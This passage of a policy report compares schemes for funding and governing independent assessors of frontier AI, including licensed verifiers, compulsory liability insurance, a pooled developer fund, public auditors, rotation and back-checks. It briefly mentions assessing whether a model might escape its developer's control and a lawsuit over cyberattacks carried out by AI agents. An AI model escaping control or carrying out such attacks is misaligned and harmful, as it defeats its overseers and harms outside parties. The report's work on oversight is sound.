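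That calculation assumes that exposure comes soon. Scholl points out that the rating agencies faced no penalty for about a decade. If the evaluator loses its licence only after ten years, the loss of 900 is worth about 347 today at 10 per cent interest, and the threshold rises to 43 per cent. The state may also hesitate to revoke a licence when few verifiers remain. Scholl believes that governments have kept large accounting firms in business for this reason, and notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000.

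Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping for lenient ones, but Scholl thinks it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. The state might be able to prevent shopping and keep some competition by assigning more work to verifiers whose findings hold up when another team repeats their tests. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy and for the state's approval. This would require the state to judge accuracy well, which the proposal's supporters doubt it can do.

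### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a precedent for this idea. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, a type of organisation that now inspects everything from cars to medical devices.

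An insurer that inspects a developer's safeguards loses money if it is too lenient. Suppose a flaw gives an AI agent a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $500 million in damage. An insurer that misses the flaw, or ignores it to please the developer, takes on an expected cost of $10 million a year without charging for it. An ordinary auditor might lose a client by reporting the flaw but lose nothing by missing it. The insurer can report the flaw to the developer and charge a higher premium until the developer fixes it.

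A developer could still look for the insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk. If five insurers' estimates of the expected cost range from $4 million to $16 million, the insurer with the lowest estimate will probably offer the cheapest policy. But it will also pay the claims if its estimate is wrong, so, unlike a lenient auditor, it has a reason to improve its inspections.

The proposal works less well for the largest disasters. Suppose another flaw has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion in damage, but the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, but the insurer's expected cost is only $10 million. The insurer would not pay $20 million for an inspection certain to find the flaw, even though that is far less than the expected damage. Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks may be systemic and global, unlike the local accidents that car insurers cover. A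 weakness shared by several models could also produce claims against many policies at once.

Higher compulsory cover would narrow the gap, and a government could take on losses above the limit if it also set the standard of inspection. Even then, the insurer needs to fear that courts will make the developer pay, so Koivula and Tlaie regard strong liability laws as a condition for the scheme. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for cyberattacks carried out by its agents. If he wins, insurers will have more reason to examine how developers contain their agents.

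Insurance also does little for people who want to read the findings. An insurer can protect itself by raising the premium without disclosing why. It might prefer secrecy, since publishing a flaw could invite lawsuits against its own customer. Insurance therefore seems best suited to fairly frequent, measurable losses, such as damage to other companies' computers, and best combined with a separate duty to report serious faults to a regulator.

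### A common fund that hires the assessors

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would select and pay assessors on behalf of all developers. Each leading company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they used in 2025, $19 billion to $100 billion a year, each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Five contributors would provide $50 million to $250 million a year, compared with the total of $71 million METR recently raised.

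With a pooled fund, an assessor's income doesn't depend on satisfying one developer. The fund could also support groups that donors overlook, and its income would grow as developers spent more. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

Developers might recover their influence by controlling the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest starting it through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, but want an independent non-profit to run it with advice from industry and civil society. They think this would also ease competition-law concerns about rivals pooling money. Even with independent managers, developers could still influence the fund if contributions stayed voluntary. If one company provided $50 million of a $150 million budget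 and threatened to leave after a harsh report, the fund could lose a third of its income by supporting the assessor. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but it would require legislation.

The fund would also control only the money, so a developer could still give assessors slow answers and incomplete records. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. Only a government or a binding contract could impose those sanctions, so pooled funding needs to come with a right of access.

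A single fund would also become the main customer for the whole profession. If its managers favoured one kind of test, or thought alarming results were bad for the industry, assessors who disagreed would have few other sources of funding, so donations and public grants should probably continue alongside it.

### Public auditors and public assignment

A government can compel access, which no fund can do alone. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio devices and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could severely harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. They also tended to do more in concentrated industries, since having few companies keeps the number of audits manageable.

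Frontier AI fits much of that description. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in tests that need access to a model's internal workings or other sensitive information. Private firms, supervised by public bodies, could audit a developer's governance and security and run standard tests that need only the model's answers. Public auditors could obtain the necessary security clearances, and developers would have less reason to fear that these auditors would pass secrets to a rival.

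Stein and colleagues also distinguish auditors whom a public body appoints from those whom the auditee selects. Both may hope to be chosen again, but publicly appointed auditors should gain by doing good work, while those the auditee selects should gain by being lenient. A state could therefore change private auditors' incentives without employing them, by assigning them to developers as Gujarat assigned them to factories. California's experts asked the state to consider this option.

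The comparison is limited evidence. Stein and colleagues studied who does the auditing in nine industries, but did not measure how well the audits work. They assume that industries have tended to adopt arrangements that suit their risks, but political accidents could explain some of the pattern, and nine cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

The main practical objection to public auditors is staffing. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country with an AI industry as large as America's would need hundreds of public auditing staff, and that examining a single threat could take up to a dozen people. They call these figures rough. Governments hire slowly and usually pay specialists less than AI companies do. Independence won't help if the public auditor lacks the skill to find faults.

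Public auditors may also face political pressure. A government that wants its own companies to win an international race may not welcome a report that delays a release. The developer can't dismiss a public auditor, but ministers may cut the auditor's budget or replace its director. Scholl doubts that any test can stay out of politics, and notes that vaccines have not, despite good evidence about them.

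Under Stein and colleagues' division of work, a public body would run the most sensitive tests itself and call on outside experts when demand rose, which would partly solve the staffing problem. Publishing the results of public audits, with narrow redactions, would make political interference easier to notice. A public body that only assigned auditors and checked a sample of their work would need fewer staff, but it would still need people who could recognise a poor evaluation.

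### Adding fixed terms, rotation and back-checks

Governments or funds could add fixed terms, rotation and back-checks to any of these systems, but these measures would help more in some than in others. A fixed, non-renewable term matters most where developers choose their verifiers, though developers could still look for a lenient verifier at each new appointment. An insurer that pays for its own mistakes needs a time limit less, and forcing a developer to change insurers would waste what the old one had learned about the developer's systems.

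When a fund or public body chooses or pays the assessors, rotation mainly keeps them from becoming too friendly with the staff they assess. Koivula and Tlaie recommend it for that reason. The ten-year limit in the Digital Services Act would be a weak check here, because an auditor that had worked at Anthropic since its founding in 2021 could stay until 2031.

Back-checks would help most in a public system, because a public auditor that misses a fault may lose nothing, while a private verifier may fear losing its licence and an insurer fears claims. The team doing the back-check would need the same version of the model and the same level of access as the first team, so developers would have to keep old versions and their records long enough for the check.

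### Are there enough auditors to rotate?

Rotation does not have to increase the total number of auditors. If five developers each need assessments of three threats, and each assessment takes 12 people (the top of Stein and colleagues' range), the total is 180 auditors. If five equally capable organisations cover each threat, they can swap developers every few years without hiring anyone, except to cover the extra time needed to learn a new company's systems. Back-checks of one assessment in five would require about 36 more people if each repeat took as much work as the original.

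The harder problem is that the skills are unevenly spread. If only one organisation can properly assess whether a model might escape its developer's control, auditors cannot be rotated for that threat. If two can, they could swap between developers, but only if each may work for several companies at once. Limiting each organisation to one developer would require five capable groups for that threat alone. Guidelines by O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues list skills that evaluations may need, from cybersecurity to mental health, and few organisations are likely to have them all.

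MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that the Illinois legislature had left about a year and a half to build the necessary auditing expertise before 2028. In that time, it is more realistic to rotate the people who lead an assessment than to rotate whole organisations, and to start back-checks with only the few tests that most affect the decision to release a model.

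Accounting firms could supply some of the missing staff. Checking whether a developer follows its written procedures is close to work accountants already do, and AB 1405 lets licensed accountants meet many of its requirements by following their own profession's standards. Using them for this work would free scarce AI specialists to test the models. But large accounting firms also sell consulting, so a state that relies on them will need to limit the other services they can sell to developers they audit, as the Digital Services Act does.
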